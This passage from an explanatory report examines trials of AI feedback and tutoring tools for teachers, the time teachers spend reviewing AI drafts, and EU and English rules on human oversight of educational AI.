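Reading a sample of the comments can reveal repeated mistakes, like those in the Munich statistics exam, but it easily misses isolated ones. If two unrelated comments out of thirty are wrong, a random sample of five has only a 31% chance of including at least one of them.

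### When suggestions help weaker teachers, and when they don't

Review depends on the reviewer's skill, so AI support might either make up for a weak teacher or make the weakness worse. Evidence from two large trials supports opposite conclusions.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 tutors who taught mathematics by chat to 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6. The researchers randomly gave about half of the tutors a button that produced three suggested replies to a pupil's mistake. A tutor could choose one, edit it or ask for another. The system based its suggestions on how experienced teachers reason about mistakes.

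Pupils passed the short end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the button and in 62% when the tutor did not. For tutors with low ratings from their employer, the pass rate was 65% with the button and 56% without it. The gain was smaller for better-rated tutors. Tutors with the button more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. Those who used it did so selectively. The researchers estimate a gain of 14 points in sessions where tutors used it. Since the overall gain was 4 points, this implies that tutors used it in only about 29% of sessions (4/14).

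The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year mathematics test, but it was poorly suited to detecting one because it lasted only about seven weeks and most pupils had some lessons with each kind of tutor.

The other trial took place in a chain of private schools in Türkiye. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly assigned teachers to receive an AI teaching assistant or to teach as usual. The assistant lowered students' motivation by 0.11 SD. It had no effect on average achievement but lowered achievement and confidence among students of lower-performing teachers. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, reports these drops as 0.129 SD for achievement and 0.183 SD for confidence.

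The Turkish teachers used the assistant differently from the American tutors. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the 193 teachers in the trial mainly used it to generate lecture notes, assignments and exams over ten weeks in spring 2025. Kirschner adds that the median conversation contained only two teacher prompts and that few conversations dealt with misconceptions or differentiation. The result is therefore a reason for concern about teachers accepting AI-generated materials too readily, but it is not evidence that AI comments on students' work do harm.

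Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft and weaker ones use it as it is. This would explain the pattern, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. They also identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, which depend on the students as well as the teaching. Many students scored near the maximum on the exams. If most of those students had stronger teachers, the exams could have missed changes in their classes.

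The contrast still suggests that it may be sensible for feedback tools to offer a choice of replies instead of a finished comment. A tutor choosing between three replies to a pupil's mistake has to think about that mistake, whereas a teacher can pass on a finished comment or worksheet without thinking about any particular student. The trials also differed in country, age group and test, so a single trial would have to compare the two designs to show whether this is what matters.

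### How much time review takes

Suppose a teacher needs two minutes to read a student's homework and three minutes to write a comment. If the model writes a draft, the time per student is

time = r + c + p × e

Here r is the time to read the work, c is the time to check the draft, p is the share of drafts the teacher edits, and e is the time each edit takes. The table uses assumed values of p = 0.2 and e = 2 minutes, except in the last row, where the teacher edits nothing (p = 0).

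| What the teacher does | Minutes per student | Class of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the work and writes the comment | 2 + 3 = 5 | 150 minutes |
| Reads the work and checks a short draft for 30 seconds | 2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 | 87 minutes |
| Reads the work and checks eight points for 20 seconds each | 2 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 5.1 | 152 minutes |
| Reads only the draft, for 30 seconds | 0.5 | 15 minutes |

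The teacher saves about an hour when the drafts are short, but no time when they are long. Not reading the students' work saves the most time, but then the teacher can't catch most false alarms or missed errors, and learns less about what each student needs next.

The Michigan trial resembles the third row. Assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI suggestions as without them, because they checked each suggestion and edited many. They produced more comments in that time, so the tool improved the feedback.

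After their trial, Google and Eedi ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students, and found a modest saving. A supervised LearnLM chat took longer than an ordinary one (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but a tutor could manage 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, and so could handle 41 an hour instead of 35, or 16% more. Almost all of the cost was the tutors' pay, and the model cost less than half a penny per chat.

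The evidence that AI saves teachers time is better for lesson planning than for feedback. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* reports that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time preparing, and the lessons were no worse. Teachers may not save as much time on feedback, because they have a different piece of work to check for every student.

### Rules and official plans

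The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tool that marks homework fits this description better than one that only offers hints. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can understand and overrule the output. A teacher who approves draft feedback without reading it would defeat the purpose of this requirement. An amendment has postponed the duties for these educational systems to December 2027.

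In England, the Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in schools cover matters such as harmful content, monitoring and data protection. The government also plans to provide AI tutors, and in its press release *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* it promises personalised one-to-one support, with tools available to schools by the end of 2027. A second announcement, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, says teachers will help design the tools and schools will test them first. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that the government chose the developers in June.

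The plan covers pupils in years 9 and 10, as the LearnLM trial did, and Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports that teachers will supervise the tests. But at 3.5 chats per tutor, approving every message for thirty pupils chatting at once would take about nine tutors. One teacher could help pupils who are stuck and look at a few conversations, but most messages would reach pupils unchecked. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that the tutors' professional body fears a lack of human oversight and wants the government to consult tutors before the rollout. The LearnLM trial can't settle that concern, so the results of the English tests should include how often the tools mislead pupils when no tutor has approved the message.
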